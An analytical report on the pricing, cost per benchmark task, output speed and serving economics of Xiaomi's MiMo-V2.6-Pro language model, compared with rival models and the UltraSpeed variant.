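Artificial Analysis introduced the measure in June 2026, when it also began counting cached input in its cost figures. For each test in the index, it multiplies the model's uncached input, cached input and output tokens by their prices, adds any charge for writing to the cache, and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the results, giving each test the same weight as in the index score:

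cost per task = sum over all tests of (weight of test × cost of test ÷ number of tasks in test)

Suppose an index had two equally weighted tests, one with 1,000 short questions that cost $20 in total and one with 100 agent tasks that cost $50. The first costs 2 cents per task and the second 50 cents, so the index's cost per task is the average of the two, 26 cents. Dividing the total of $70 by all 1,100 tasks would give about 6 cents. Equal weighting makes the figure a better guide to the cost of long jobs, but a worse one for customers who mostly ask short questions.

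Artificial Analysis uses either the developer's own API price or the median across providers, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. It takes token counts from the provider where possible. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it now bases the cached share of input on live measurements of the model's typical cache hit rate instead of the rate during the test. A model's cost per task can therefore change even if its prices and answers stay the same.

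"Per task" means per task attempted, including failures. In AA-Briefcase, one of the office-work tests, an agent may take up to 500 turns and has a tool for giving up, so a model that gives up early would look cheap.

Pro generated 140 million output tokens on the whole index, which cost about $122 at $0.87 per million. At Kimi K3's output price, the same tokens would have cost $2,100.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs two to three times as much per task as its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, although their token prices are the same. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* lists the older model's cost per task as $0.05. The new model generated 25% more output tokens (140 million against 112 million), so most of the increase probably comes from input. Longer agent runs or images would increase input. Artificial Analysis sends page images to models that can read them, and V2.5-Pro could not.

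Customers whom Xiaomi moved from V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro in October kept the same token prices, but the increase may have raised their bills. In return, they got a model that scored 46 instead of 26.

### Pro among other large open-weight models

Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* compares Pro with 113 other open-weight models of more than 150 billion parameters. At launch, Pro's input price of $0.435 was 45% above the group's median of $0.30, and its output price of $0.87 was 23% below the median of $1.13.

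Pro's list price was typical of its class. The firm also publishes a blended price that assumes seven cached input tokens and two uncached ones for every output token. On that basis, Pro costs about 18 cents per million tokens, while a model with median input and output prices and a 90% discount on cached input would cost 19 cents.

Artificial Analysis called Pro "reasonably priced" and ranked it 12th of 114 on cost, presumably counting from the cheapest, but probably far fewer than 114 models had cost data. Pro's 140 million output tokens matched the class median and ranked 18th for token use, which implies a group of about 35 models. Among 35 models, 12th place is in the second-cheapest quarter rather than the cheapest 11%, which would fit the firm's rating of 2 out of 4 for cost.

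Pro can still fairly be called cheap. It had the highest score in its class, so none of the cheaper models scored better. V2.5-Pro, for example, would rank above it on cost but scored much lower. The ranking also leaves out proprietary models, which many customers would otherwise buy.

### Rivals on the same version of the index

The scores below come from version 4.3 of the index and its minor update 4.3.2, which was current when Pro came out. "Max" and "high" are reasoning settings. Dashes mark missing figures.

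| | Weights | Score | Cost per task | Multiple of Pro's cost | Input / output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | open | 46 | $0.13 | 1 | $0.435 / $0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | closed | 53 | over $2 | over 15 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | closed | 53 | over $0.82 | over 6 | $10 / $50 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 46 | — | — | $2 / $6 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | open | 44 | $2.00 | 15 | $3 / $15 |
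| Grok 4.6 (high) | closed | 44 | $1.86 | 14 | $2 / $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | closed | 42 | $1.40 | 11 | $2 / $12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 41 | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 39 | — | — | — |

The costs for Astra and Fable are lower limits. Astra cost $0.82 at its lowest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis, so it must have cost more at the highest. Fable's limit follows from Astra's, since Astra cost about 40% as much as Fable. The scores for Grok 4.7, Gemini and DeepSeek come from Franzen, who also links to a VentureBeat report that Grok 4.7 kept its predecessor's prices but used a lot of tokens.

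Reasoning settings greatly affect the cost of a task. At its low setting, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, scored 27, used 11 million output tokens and cost $0.14 per task. At max, it scored 42, used 122 million output tokens and cost ten times as much per task. For about $0.14 per task, a customer could choose between Terra at low, which scored 27, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46.

Grok 4.6 is the most surprising case because its tasks cost 14 times as much as Pro's. One would expect them to cost perhaps 5 times as much, since Grok's uncached input costs about 5 times as much as Pro's and its output about 7 times as much, but it generated a third fewer output tokens.

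Cached input can explain the gap. Grok's costs 139 times as much as Pro's. A later run gives an idea of the amounts: on version 5 of the index, Grok 4.6 took in 4.55 billion input tokens and generated 79.9 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. If 93% of that input were cached, the average that Xiaomi's engineers measured on their own servers, the workload would cost:

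| | At Grok 4.6's prices | At Pro's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $2,116 | $15 |
| Uncached input | $637 | $139 |
| Output | $479 | $70 |
| Total | $3,232 | $223 |

The same number of tokens costs about 14 times as much at Grok's prices. For work that sends little repeated text, the gap would be much closer to the 5 to 7 times in the price lists.

Pro's closest competitor on cost was probably GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, which scored 42. Shortly before Pro came out, Artificial Analysis listed the models on its cost-efficiency frontier, the models that no other model beat on both score and cost. The list included GLM-5.3-Flash but not Terra's low setting, which scored 27 for $0.14. If the firm included that setting in the comparison, some model on the list must have scored at least 27 for $0.14 or less, and GLM-5.3-Flash is the only candidate. It would then have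 cost about as much as Pro or less.

DeepSeek's Flash models are also very cheap. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the version of V4 Flash released at the end of July cost $0.03 per task. The table omits this figure because it comes from an older version of the index, but V4.1 Flash may well cost less per task than MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

### Is Pro's price 1/20 to 1/60 of foreign models'?

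According to IT之家, Xiaomi's comparison is with foreign models "of equal intelligence", but the report doesn't include their names. The range fits the list prices of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though both scored seven points higher than Pro.

Grok 4.7 was the foreign model that matched Pro's score. At $2 and $6, its tokens cost about 5 and 7 times as much as Pro's, so an accurate claim based on list prices would have been that Pro costs 1/5 to 1/7 as much.

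Xiaomi compares better on cost per task. Pro's cost was 1/11 of Terra's at max and 1/14 of Grok 4.6's at the high setting. Grok 4.6's extra-high setting cost $2.32 for the same score of 44, so Pro's cost was 1/18 of that. For the ratio to reach 1/20, a rival's tasks would have to cost $2.60 each, and for 1/60, $7.80. Grok 4.7 could have passed $2.60 if it used many more tokens than Grok 4.6. Astra and Fable probably passed $2.60 at max, but they were more capable.

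Astra at its low setting is a harder test of the claim. It cost $0.82 per task, about 6 times as much as Pro, and was on the same cost-efficiency frontier as GLM-5.3-Flash. If GLM-5.3-Flash really cost $0.14 or less, Astra's low setting must have scored more than 42 to be on that frontier. Pro would then cost about 1/6 as much as a foreign model of roughly equal intelligence.

The choice of rival matters even more for V2.5-Pro, which scored 26 at $0.05 per task. In Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30 at $2.49 per task, about 50 times as much. Terra, also an American model, scored 30 at its medium setting but cost $0.18, less than 4 times as much as V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi could have cited Sonnet to support its range, while a competitor could have used Terra to dispute it.

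Comparisons before the May price cut showed smaller savings. In March, running the whole index cost $348 with MiMo-V2-Pro, about one-seventh of the $2,304 it cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) put V2.5-Pro and two other Chinese models at between half and one-sixth of the price of leading proprietary models with comparable intelligence.

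Long agent tasks on Pro cost an estimated 1/10 to 1/20 as much as on the foreign models with the closest scores, when those models run at high reasoning settings. The gap is smaller for work with little cached input, and smaller still against a rival that does the job with less reasoning.

### How failures raise the cost

A customer who needs a bug fixed pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one. If every attempt has the same chance of success, and the customer retries until one works, the average cost is:

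cost per solved task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose Pro solves half of a company's tasks at $0.13 per attempt, and a rival solves three-quarters at $1.86 per attempt. These success rates are invented. They can't be taken from the index score, which combines several kinds of grade and isn't the percentage of tasks a model solves.

| Cost per solved task | Pro, 50% success | Rival, 75% success |
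|---|---|---|
| Software checks the result for free | $0.26 | $2.48 |
| A person checks it, at $4 per attempt | $8.26 | $7.81 |

A programmer whose test suite shows at once whether a fix works can check Pro's output for free. In that case, failures double Pro's cost per finished task, but Pro is still far cheaper than the rival. Pro's success rate would have to fall to about 5% before the rival became the better choice.

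When a person has to check every answer, the model's price hardly matters. At $40 an hour, four dollars pays for six minutes of that person's time. In this example, the two models cost the same per finished task if checking an answer takes five minutes, and the rival is cheaper if it takes longer. If Pro solved 70% of the tasks instead of 50%, they would break even at about 36 minutes.

PitchBook (2026), in research for investors, makes a similar argument in favor of Anthropic. It estimates that a typical business task costs about $2.56 to complete with its preferred model and $5.83 with the lowest-priced one, and it warns that the cost of human time spent on failures can outweigh the savings from a lower price. That effect depends heavily on how long people spend on each failure, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

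The formula probably understates the cost of weaker models because attempts aren't independent. A model that fails a task once may fail it every time, so retrying can add cost without producing a solution. A common compromise is to send each task to the cheap model first and pass only the failures to an expensive one. In the example with free checking, trying Pro once and sending its failures to the rival would cost an average of $1.06 per task, compared with $1.86 for sending everything to the rival. The rival's success rate might be lower, though, because it would get only the harder tasks.

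### What has changed since October

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. It dropped three tests, added harder ones in programming and scientific work, and replaced others with more difficult versions. Scores fell and costs rose. For example, the score for Grok 4.6 at its extra-high setting fell from 44 to 31, while its cost per task rose from $2.32 to $4.68.

Pro appears to have no published score or cost per task on version 5 as of early December. This is not unusual, as Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language model designs, found version 5 scores for only 15 of 87 models on 2 November. He warns that score differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

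The warning applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released on 23 October. It scored 46 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, the same as MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on the easier version. Kimi K3 at its low setting fell from 34 to 17 between the two versions, so K3.1 Pro is almost certainly well ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It is also more expensive. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from ModelIndex.ai, lists its prices as $2 for input (about 5 times MiMo-V2.6-Pro's price), $10 for output (about 11 times) and $0.20 for cached input (about 56 times).

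Pro has become cheaper relative to other large open-weight models because their median prices have risen while its own has stayed the same. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis put the medians at $0.43 for input and $1.84 for output. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* put them at $0.53 and $2.10 on 2 December. Pro's input price was 45% above the median in September and is now 18% below it, and its output price is less than half the median.

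## How fast does the model answer?

At launch, Pro generated 51.3 tokens per second in tests by Artificial Analysis, so 50,000 output tokens took about 16 minutes. That was slower than average for a large open-weight model, though far faster than people read. Most of the wait for an answer comes from the reasoning Pro writes first.

### Three measures of speed

The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token. It covers the trip across the network, any queue at the server and the prefill, so it usually grows with the length of the prompt and shrinks if the server has most of the prompt cached. Output speed is the number of tokens that arrive per second after that. The total response time follows from the two:

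total response time = time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed

Around October, Artificial Analysis listed speeds for two companies hosting the previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with reasoning switched off. One of them, DeepInfra, took 1.5 seconds to send the first token and then generated 38 tokens per second. By the formula, a 500-token answer takes 1.5 + 13.2 = 14.7 seconds, and Artificial Analysis listed 14.76 seconds.

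Reasoning makes the wait much longer. If the first token takes two seconds, the summary in the earlier example starts after about 80 seconds. Many programs hide the reasoning, so the user would see an empty screen until then.

For this reason, Artificial Analysis also reports the time to first answer token, which includes the reasoning. The comparison site LMSpeed lists V2.5-Pro at 2.13 seconds to the first token and 53.87 seconds to the first answer token. The gap corresponds to about 2,500 tokens of reasoning at 48 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis gives for that model. LMSpeed lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.44 seconds for both measures, presumably because the listing is for the model without reasoning.

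No published test appears to measure how long Pro takes to start answering a very long prompt. The research group Epoch AI has run such tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two seconds in these examples would almost certainly be far too low for a million-token prompt unless most of it was cached.

### 51 or 134 tokens per second?

At launch, Pro's speed of 51.3 ranked 44th of 114 in its class, where the average was 67. The rank and the average seem to conflict, because 44th is in the faster half but 51.3 is below average. The firm probably had speeds for only some of the 114 models, as seems to be true of its cost data. A few very fast models could also have raised the average.

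On launch day, however, Franzen credited the same firm with a figure of roughly 134. The difference is large for an agent such as the one in the 50-call example, which generates 50,000 output tokens:

| Output speed, tokens per second | Time to generate 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 51.3 | 16.2 minutes |
| 134 | 6.2 minutes |
| 1,000 (UltraSpeed) | 50 seconds |

According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis measured its September speeds by sending each API a set of prompts every three hours from a Google data center in the central United States. The headline speed was the median for 10,000-token prompts over the previous 72 hours. The firm normally uses the developer's own API for a model's headline figures, so both numbers probably describe Xiaomi's API.

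A full 72 hours contains about 24 rounds of tests, but a model released that day has had only a few. If the first rounds ran before many customers arrived, Xiaomi's servers had spare capacity and could have answered each request faster. The median speed would then have dropped as traffic grew. This is the simplest explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Franzen may also have used a figure for a different prompt length, host or model, such as Flash. The type of text also affects speed, because servers generate predictable text faster. The firm's later change of method can't explain the difference, because both figures date from September. Neither source gives enough detail to establish the cause.

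The lower figure, near 51 tokens per second, is a better guide to what customers get than the higher one, near 134. V2.5-Pro, which has the same number of active parameters, ran at 48 tokens per second, and results from November also fit the lower figure much better.

### Speeds since launch

Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed on 3 November. It now divides a request's output tokens by the request's full duration, including the wait for the first token. With a two-second wait, the speed of a 500-token answer falls from 51.3 tokens per second under the old definition to about 43. For a 5,000-token answer, it falls only to about 50, because the wait is a small part of the full duration.

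At the same time, the firm changed its headline speed to a five-day average across prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and agent tasks with many turns. A failed request now counts as a speed of zero. The firm also now uses each provider's token counts. It used to count every model's output with an OpenAI tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the launch speed of 51.3 doesn't quite use the tokens that Xiaomi bills. Because of these changes, newer figures aren't directly comparable with the launch speed.

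By mid-November, Pro took about 44 seconds to send its first answer token on Xiaomi's API, according to the summary in Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi*. The table on the same page gives about 39 seconds, probably from a slightly different date. About 0.6% of requests failed. The page gives no output speed, but Artificial Analysis estimates that Pro generates text for 36 minutes on an average Intelligence Index task.

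That estimate can be used to check the launch figures. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis reports a score of 30 for Pro and a cost of $0.26 per task. At 134 tokens per second, Pro would generate about 290,000 tokens in 36 minutes. Those tokens would cost $0.25, leaving less than a cent for all the input, which is hardly possible for long agent tasks. At 51.3 tokens per second, the output would cost about $0.10 and the input $0.16, which is much more plausible.

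The smaller model, Flash, doesn't necessarily save time. It sends its first answer token about four to eight seconds sooner than Pro but takes 48 minutes per task, so it must either generate more tokens than Pro or generate them more slowly.

Speeds for V2.6-Pro on other companies' servers do not seem to be available yet. Figures for V2.5-Pro suggest that changing hosts makes only a modest difference. Zyphra reached 53 tokens per second and DeepInfra 38, compared with 48 for the model as a whole. They sent the first token after 1.08 and 1.5 seconds, sooner than the 2.13 seconds LMSpeed lists, possibly because the tests run in the United States, which favors nearby servers. By December, Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed only one host, GMI, and gave no speed for it.

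### Why generating text is slow

Decoding is slow mainly because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its setup guide, *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, calls for eight Nvidia H200 chips. To generate a token, the chips have to read all 42 billion active parameters, or 42 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Each H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, so the eight together need about 1.1 milliseconds.

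The arithmetic takes far less time. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, and the eight chips could finish all of these in about 5 millionths of a second at their peak rate, so they would spend more than 99% of the time waiting for data. Prefill uses the chips much more efficiently because the server can read each parameter once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens.

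Providers reduce this waste by batching. The server generates the next token for many customers in the same pass through the model, so that it can use each parameter it reads for several of them. But each pass takes longer, since different customers' tokens need different experts. V2.5-Pro uses 8 of 384 experts per token in nearly every layer. If tokens chose experts at random, the limits set by reading parameters alone would be roughly:

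| Customers in the batch | Parameters read per pass | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 GB | 914 | 914 |
| 8 | 176 GB | 218 | 1,750 |
| 32 | 511 GB | 75 | 2,400 |
| 256 | 1,015 GB | 38 | 9,700 |

With 256 customers instead of one, the same machine produces almost 11 times as many tokens, so the provider can charge much less per token. However, each customer receives tokens at about 1/24 of the speed.

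These are only rough limits. Real servers also have to read each customer's KV cache and pass data between chips, which slows them down. Eight H200s would not have enough memory for the weights and 256 long conversations, so large providers spread a model over more chips.

A provider could look faster in tests by putting the tester's requests in small batches. Artificial Analysis forbids this and checks for it by sending the same requests from separate accounts that the provider has no reason to recognize.

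Xiaomi's flagship has become slower, possibly because of batching. The technology site Dataconomy reported that MiMo-V2-Pro, the model from March, ran at 94.3 tokens per second on Xiaomi's API, compared with a median of 66 for comparable models. V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro ran at about half the speed of V2-Pro. Xiaomi cut its prices sharply in between. Larger batches would explain both the lower price and the lower speed, but a change in the hardware or the number of customers could also have slowed the model.

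### Multi-token prediction

A server can also generate several tokens per pass for the same customer. V2.5-Pro has three small extra layers that predict the next few tokens, a technique called multi-token prediction. The full model then checks the predicted tokens in parallel, which it can do because they are already available, like the tokens in a prompt.

For example, when the model is writing a program and has reached "for i in", the extra layers might guess "range", "(" and "10". The full model predicts the same first two tokens, but "n" instead of "10". The server keeps "range" and "(" and replaces "10" with "n", so one pass produces three new tokens. If all three guesses had been right, the pass would also have produced a fourth token, the full model's prediction of what comes next. If the first guess had been wrong, the pass would have produced one token, the same as without guessing.

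The checking step keeps guessing from changing the quality of the text. When the model picks tokens partly at random, the server accepts or rejects guesses by a rule that gives every token the same probability as in ordinary decoding.

vLLM's guide puts the gain for V2.5-Pro at about three times the output speed. If drafting and checking cost nothing extra, that would require an average of three tokens per pass, with each guess right about 80% of the time when the ones before it are right. Routine code may well reach that rate, while unusual names or figures probably fall short of it. A customer can therefore see quite different speeds from the same server on the same day.

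The gain also depends on the batch size. Each guessed token may need different experts, so checking four tokens can require reading more parameters than generating one. In very large batches, the chips have less idle time for checking, and wrong guesses begin to use computing time that could have served other customers.

### How UltraSpeed passed 1,000 tokens per second

Xiaomi introduced UltraSpeed, a faster version of V2.5-Pro, on 8 June 2026. It was developed with TileRT, which makes software for running models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second, with a peak of about 1,200, on one server with eight data-center GPUs that anyone can buy. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) called this a first for a trillion-parameter model. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq also reach high speeds, but with chips of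 their own design.

Customers could expect roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens per second from the UltraSpeed version of V2.5-Pro, according to *MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed* from Vercel, a cloud platform that offers the model. OraCore's *Xiaomi MiMo pushes 1T model to 1000 tokens/s* gives the same range, compared with 50 to 100 for the ordinary V2.5-Pro.

Xiaomi stored the experts in 4 bits per parameter and left the rest of the model at its original precision, because rounding the whole model to 4 bits had damaged its reasoning and programming. The experts hold about 98% of the parameters, so this still nearly halves the model's size. Xiaomi also continued training the model with the rounding in place so that it could adapt to the lost precision. In Xiaomi's own tests, the result was essentially as good as the 8-bit version.

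For a single token, the server reads roughly 32 gigabytes from memory instead of 42. The saving is limited because only about half of the 42 billion active parameters belong to experts. It grows when the server checks several guessed tokens together, because they use more experts. For eight tokens, the server reads about 99 gigabytes instead of 176.

**DFlash** is a method from outside Xiaomi for speculative decoding, which means guessing tokens and checking them afterwards. Usually a small draft model guesses the tokens one at a time, each based on the previous one, so a longer draft takes longer to write. A better draft model makes fewer mistakes but is also slower. DFlash gives the draft model a block of blank positions to fill in one pass, so drafting eight tokens takes one pass of the small model instead of eight. The full model then checks the block as before.

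Xiaomi adapted the method to long prompts. Its draft model uses only a fixed window of recent text, so drafting takes no longer after 500,000 tokens than after 5,000. Xiaomi trained the draft model with the large model as its teacher, which should make their predictions similar. The gains were largest in programming and agent work, where much of the text is predictable.

At 1,000 tokens per second, small software delays matter. If each pass yields five tokens, the server has 5 milliseconds per pass, or about 70 millionths of a second for each of the model's 70 layers. Ordinary serving software starts a separate GPU program for many of the steps within a layer, and the chips can sit idle between them. TileRT's runtime is designed to split the work into small pieces and overlap them, so that a chip can calculate one piece while it fetches data for the next or exchanges results with another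 chip. TileRT also wrote GPU programs specifically for Xiaomi's 4-bit format and for DFlash.

Software like this can greatly affect speed, even on the same hardware. When vLLM ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B, its developers found that it spent about half of its decode time on one kind of exchange between chips. The model's answers were correct, but vLLM had failed to combine those exchanges with neighboring steps.

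UltraSpeed almost certainly also depends on small batches, since such speeds would be very difficult to reach on eight GPUs if each pass served dozens of customers. That would explain why Xiaomi had so little capacity to offer. Customers had to apply for a trial from 9 to 23 June, and Xiaomi gave priority to companies and professional developers. Approved users could also try the model in a free chat for up to 30 minutes per session. Xiaomi later extended the trial without setting an end date. The API price was three times that of V2.5-Pro, or about $2.61 per million output tokens, for roughly ten times the speed.

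### UltraSpeed for V2.6-Pro

The current version costs ten times as much as Pro. Xiaomi charges $4.35 per million uncached input tokens, $0.036 per million cached input tokens and $8.70 per million output tokens.

Xiaomi advertises UltraSpeed at up to 20 times Pro's output speed, but no one seems to have published a measurement. The new version may be no faster than the old one. If the ordinary model runs at 50 to 100 tokens per second and UltraSpeed at 500 to 1,000, UltraSpeed is 10 times as fast at either end of the range, and 20 times as fast only when its top speed is compared with the ordinary model's lowest. Twenty times the launch figure of 51.3 tokens per second is also about 1,030, close to the June result. Twenty times 134 would be almost 2,700, which Xiaomi would surely have advertised.

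V2.6-Pro's published weights also appear to be mostly in 4-bit form. If Xiaomi's ordinary API uses them in that form, UltraSpeed's extra speed must come from smaller batches, better drafting and faster software.

Xiaomi's price list includes UltraSpeed among its ordinary real-time models, with no mention of an application process. Customers who pay per token needed approval in June, and it is unclear whether they still do.

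Subscribers to the two larger Token Plans have had temporary access to UltraSpeed since 19 November. The June version was not available to subscribers. If Xiaomi deducts credits at ten times Pro's rate, as the price list does, a month of the Max plan covers at most 13.7 million output tokens. UltraSpeed could generate that many in less than four hours at 1,000 tokens per second. IT之家 mentions financial trading and real-time risk control as suitable uses, but the plan can be used only with programming tools.

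### When UltraSpeed is worth the price

UltraSpeed is worth paying for when someone is waiting for a long piece of output and the prompt is short or mostly cached. The table compares the extra cost with the time saved, assuming 51.3 tokens per second for Pro and 1,000 for UltraSpeed:

| Job | Extra cost | Decode time saved | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens of output from a very short prompt | $0.39 | 15.4 minutes | $1.52 |
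| 50-call agent run, every possible cache hit | $1.19 | 15.4 minutes | $4.64 |
| The same run without caching | $18.69 | 15.4 minutes | $73 |
| One question about a 200,000-token contract, 2,000-token answer | $0.80 | 37 seconds | $78 |

UltraSpeed is clearly worth the extra money on the second job if the programmer earns $40 an hour and has nothing else to do while the agent works. It is a poor choice for the contract because nearly all the extra money goes on input, while the speed Xiaomi advertises is for output.

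A whole agent run speeds up by much less than 20 times. Suppose each of the 50 calls takes two seconds to produce its first token and is followed by five seconds of tool use. Those delays add up to 350 seconds with either model. The run takes about 22 minutes with Pro and just under 7 with UltraSpeed, so it finishes a little over three times as fast. If the tools are slow, for example if every change triggers a ten-minute test suite, the customer would hardly notice the difference.

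UltraSpeed helps only when each step depends on the result of the one before, as when an agent edits a file, runs it and reads the error. Xiaomi suggests using the extra speed to try dozens of lines of reasoning and pick the best, but customers can run independent attempts in parallel on Pro for a tenth of the price, within any limits Xiaomi sets on simultaneous requests.

The company also recommends UltraSpeed for high-frequency trading and says it responds within milliseconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, one token takes a millisecond, and 500 tokens of reasoning take half a second. The wait for the first token, which was about two seconds for the ordinary V2.5-Pro, adds to that. Such a delay could be acceptable for a fraud check on a large bank transfer, but it is too long for high-frequency trading.

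For work that can run overnight, the relevant comparison is with Pro's batch rate, and UltraSpeed costs 20 times as much as that.

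## Why can the price be so low?

Pro is cheap mainly because it costs little to serve, especially when prompts are long. But Xiaomi also seems to charge less than it could. It almost certainly copied its May 2026 prices from DeepSeek, and it kept them when DeepSeek raised its own in August.

There is fairly good evidence that Xiaomi's price covers the cost of running its servers, except perhaps for very long prompts. It very likely doesn't also cover research and training, so whether the price is subsidized depends on whether those costs are counted.

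### Most layers use only the last 128 tokens

Pro's low cost comes partly from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters for each token. But Xiaomi's competitors use the same kind of design. Xiaomi's description of V2.5-Pro lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and Moonshot's older Kimi K2 at 32 billion out of 1.04 trillion.

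Pro's attention design is more unusual. Attention is the step in which a layer uses the keys and values of earlier tokens to process the current one. A layer with full attention can use every earlier token in the prompt, while a layer with sliding-window attention can use only the most recent ones. Of V2.5-Pro's 70 layers, 60 use a 128-token window and 10 use full attention. Xiaomi had already used a 128-token window in a smaller model, with five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

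Without its ten full-attention layers, the model could not connect a question to a passage half a million tokens earlier. Information can move at most 128 tokens per window layer, so 60 window layers could carry it only about 7,700 tokens.

The effect on the KV cache is easy to calculate. For each token, a layer computes eight keys of 192 numbers and eight values of 128 numbers, or 2,560 numbers in all. At 16 bits each, they take up 5,120 bytes. For a full context window of 1,048,576 tokens, the cache needs:

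| | Tokens stored per layer | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full-attention layers | 1,048,576 | 53.69 GB |
| Sixty window layers | 128 | 0.04 GB |
| All 70 layers of V2.5-Pro | | 53.73 GB |
| Seventy full-attention layers, for comparison | 1,048,576 | 375.81 GB |

V2.5-Pro's cache is therefore about one seventh the size it would be with full attention in every layer, and ten layers hold nearly all of it. The reduction is smaller for short prompts. At 1,000 tokens the cache is a quarter of the full-attention size, and at 128 tokens or fewer it is the same size.

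A smaller cache also makes decoding cheaper. Customers in the same batch share the model's parameters, but the server must read each customer's whole cache to generate their next token. With a million tokens of context, each customer adds about 54 gigabytes of reading per step instead of 376.

According to the V2.6 technical report, V2.6-Pro has the same 60 window layers and 10 full ones, the same 128-token window and the same key and value sizes, so the arithmetic above applies to it too. The new image and audio components add only about 0.1% to its parameters.

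Two other changes should make V2.6-Pro cheaper to serve than its predecessor. Xiaomi trained it to work with 4-bit parameters, and its new draft model predicts seven tokens at once. Since Xiaomi kept the old price, its margin per token has probably improved.

### Why a small cache makes a 99% discount affordable

Suppose an agent resends a history of 100,000 tokens. If the server must reprocess it, the arithmetic for the parameters alone takes eight H200 chips about half a second at their peak rate, and real servers run well below that rate. If the history is cached, the server only has to load about 5 gigabytes. Xiaomi's cache system reached 170 gigabytes per second in its developers' tests, and at that speed loading would take 0.03 seconds. If every layer used full attention, the server would have to load 36 gigabytes, which would take 0.2 seconds.

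Even that short wait mostly disappears, because the server loads the cache for one layer while it computes another. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* reports that the remaining overhead of reading the cache is close to zero.

Storage space matters more than loading time. A terabyte holds about 195 histories of 100,000 tokens each, compared with 28 under full attention. Xiaomi can therefore keep each history longer before deleting it, so more requests hit the cache and the servers do less prefill.

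Xiaomi keeps much of the cache in spare memory and on the built-in drives of its GPU servers, and it counts the extra storage cost as zero. This slightly understates the cost, since the memory could have other uses and memory chips have become expensive, but the extra cost is probably small.

The discount also costs Xiaomi less revenue than it might seem. Even with every possible cache hit, uncached input and output make up 88% of the bill for the 50-call agent run, so revenue from them has to cover most of the cost of the servers.

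Very long prompts still slow the model down, because its ten full-attention layers compare each new token with all the cached ones. Xiaomi's engineers measured how quickly V2.5 servers process a block of about 16,000 new tokens. With a million tokens already cached, the speed was about 12% of what it was with none.

What Xiaomi charges rises much less, by about 50%, from 0.7 cents for the new tokens alone to 1.1 cents with the million cached tokens before them. Before May, Xiaomi charged double for prompts above 256K tokens, which reflected part of the difference. If it loses money on any requests, it most likely does so on those with long cached prompts.

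### Xiaomi's explanation for the May cut

When it announced the price cut, Xiaomi credited "the continuous improvement of underlying technologies". Its engineers published the details on 30 May, three days after the cut, according to 环球网's *最高降价99%背后*. They presented the lower prices as passing savings on to users.

The price cut came from a change in the serving software. V2.5-Pro already had the same 60 window layers in April, when its input cost more than twice as much. But SGLang, the open-source program Xiaomi used when it opened its API, stored the full cache even for those layers. Xiaomi got most of the sevenfold saving only after its engineers rewrote that part of the system.

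The engineers also reported three improvements to prefill. The smaller cache let them spread the experts over half as many chips, which improved performance by about 40%. Sending requests to servers that already held the matching text raised each server's input throughput by about 30%. Changing a Linux memory setting that had caused random delays added another 10%.

If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 2.0. The price of uncached input fell by a factor of 2.3. For decode, the engineers reported room for about five times as much cache, which allows larger batches, and the output price fell by a factor of 3.4. The engineering changes could therefore plausibly explain most of both price cuts. But the gains may overlap, and the engineers don't say when they made each change, so some changes may already have been in place when Xiaomi set the April price.

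The price of cached input fell by a factor of 55, far more than any of the improvements described, so the old price was probably well above cost.

### Xiaomi and DeepSeek charged the same

Xiaomi adopted DeepSeek's V4-Pro prices for cached input, uncached input and output within days of DeepSeek's announcement on 22 May that it would keep them. They had been part of a temporary discount due to end that month. V4-Pro cost ¥3 per million uncached input tokens, according to Zhang in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, and $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*.

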